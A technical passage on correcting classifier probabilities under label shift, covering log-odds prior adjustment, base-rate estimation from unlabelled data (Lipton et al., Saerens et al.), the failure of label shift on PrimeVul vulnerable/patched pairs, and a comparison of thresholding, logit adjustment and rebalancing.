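If the old and new base rates are known, a simple formula adjusts a model's probabilities without any training. Under label shift, the cases within each class stay alike, so the likelihood ratio of any piece of evidence stays the same. Only the prior odds change. In logarithms, with π₁ as the old base rate and π₂ as the new one:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π₂/(1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁/(1 − π₁))

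*Evidence‐based use of scalable biomarkers to increase diagnostic efficiency* considers autism base rates from 10%, for children flagged by a general screening questionnaire, to 50%, which is typical of specialist clinics. Suppose a classifier trained at a clinic with a 50% base rate gives a flagged child a 0.5 probability of autism. Both the child's log-odds and the old prior log-odds are zero. The new prior log-odds, at a 10% base rate, are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The corrected log-odds are therefore also −2.20, a probability of 0.1.

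This child's evidence favoured neither answer, so the corrected probability equals the new base rate. A child given a probability of 0.9 at the clinic would get 0.5 among the screened children. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by that class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The formula assumes that the model was calibrated at the old base rate. If an overconfident model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, adding the usual constant moves its threshold only half as far as necessary. The old base rate must also be the one the model learned, which after oversampling is the rate in the oversampled data. Applying the formula to the model's output is more reliable than stating the new base rate in a prompt, which moved some of Laubrock's models far too little and others far too much.

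### Estimating an unknown base rate

Often nobody knows the new base rate, because the new cases have no labels. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. In January, it labels 5% of patients positive. The true rate is probably higher still, because a classifier trained on data with so little pneumonia tends to label uncertain cases negative.

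The share of "yes" answers comes from true positives and false alarms:

share of "yes" = π₂ · TPR + (1 − π₂) · (1 − TNR)

One can measure TPR and TNR on labelled data from the old population. Under label shift they stay the same, so counting the model's answers in the new population is enough to find π₂:

π₂ = (share of "yes" − false alarm rate) / (TPR − false alarm rate)

Suppose the pneumonia classifier detects half of the cases and has a false alarm rate of 0.05%. In August it would label about 0.1% of patients positive, as in the example. The 5% labeled positive in January would then imply that 9.9% of patients have pneumonia.

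Lipton and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes by treating the confusion matrix as a system of linear equations. The method works even with biased or badly calibrated models, as long as the matrix is invertible. For two classes, TPR must differ from the false alarm rate. The difference is Peirce's index again, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies sampling error. For the d' = 1 model with its threshold at the midpoint, the base rate estimated from 1,000 unlabelled cases with 20% positives has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if the recalls are known exactly. A model that answers "yes" to everything gives no estimate, though its underlying probabilities may still contain enough information for one.

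*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a procedure for estimating the new base rate directly from the model's probabilities. It starts with the old base rate as a guess, corrects each new case's probability for that guess, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. For the d' = 1 model trained on balanced data and applied to a large population with 20% positives, the first average is about 44%, and further rounds bring the estimate down towards 20%. Unlike counting answers, this procedure needs calibrated probabilities.

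In a companion paper, Latinne and colleagues (2001) applied the procedure to a logistic regression that labelled maps from remote sensing data. This raised the share of correct classifications by 5.8%.

### When label shift fails

Both methods can give badly wrong estimates if the cases within a class change. The vulnerability detector CodeT5 flagged about 15% of the vulnerable functions and 1% of the safe ones in PrimeVul's full test set. On the pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, it flagged about 14% of each. With these figures, the counting formula gives a base rate of about 94%, but the true rate in the pairs is exactly 50%. The patched functions look far more like vulnerable code than ordinary safe functions do, so the old false alarm rate no longer applies.

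Unlabelled data would not reveal this error, since 94% is a possible base rate. The estimate would signal a problem only if it fell below 0% or above 100% by more than sampling error could explain. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a looser assumption, that each class contains unknown subclasses whose shares can change separately. Ordinary safe functions and patched ones could be two such subclasses.

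A model's probabilities need no correction when the base rate changes because of covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to see more patients with severe symptoms, while the probability of disease given those symptoms stays the same. Adjusting the log-odds for the new base rate would then count the change twice, because the inputs already reflect it.

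Lipton and colleagues suggest that label shift is plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label. During a pneumonia epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than at other times, so a model that assumes covariate shift will underestimate the risk. Resampling a benchmark's items at random within each label guarantees that the label shift assumption holds. New items from another source usually don't satisfy it exactly, and even rewording the prompt can change a model's recall on each label.

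### Comparing the remedies

Someone with a misplaced threshold can choose a new one on labelled validation data, adjust the logits, or rebalance the classes and retrain.

| Remedy | What it requires | Effect on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores and labelled validation cases | None |
| Logit adjustment | Calibrated scores and both base rates | Fits them to the new base rate |
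| Rebalancing | Retraining | Fits them to the artificial balance |

Choosing a threshold requires the fewest assumptions about the scores. If label shift holds, the validation cases don't need the same class balance as the new population, because one can weight each class's recall by the new base rate. But the threshold is only as reliable as the recall estimates, which are noisy when one class is rare.

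Logit adjustment applies the prior correction and needs no labelled cases from the new population. For a calibrated two-class model, it gives the same yes/no answers as a suitable change of threshold. Adjusting from a 50% to a 10% base rate, for example, gives the same answers as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Logit adjustment also makes the probabilities correct, which matters if a doctor will read them or combine them with other evidence. Contextual calibration makes a similar adjustment, but estimates the model's default bias from an empty input instead of using a base rate.

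Rebalancing damages calibration unless someone corrects the probabilities afterwards. Saerens and colleagues point out that probabilities learned at one class balance are not valid at another. For example, the d' = 1 model's Brier score was 0.199 instead of 0.135 when its probabilities were based on a balanced population but only 20% of cases were positive. Logit adjustment corrects this completely in the equal-variance model when the artificial balance is used as the old base rate. Rebalancing helps during training, when it can keep a model from collapsing onto the common answer, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' hospital data.

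None of these remedies improves the ranking of cases. A new threshold does not change the scores, and logit adjustment adds the same constant to every score, so the order stays the same. Retraining on rebalanced data can reorder some cases, but repeating or reweighting examples adds no information about what separates the classes.
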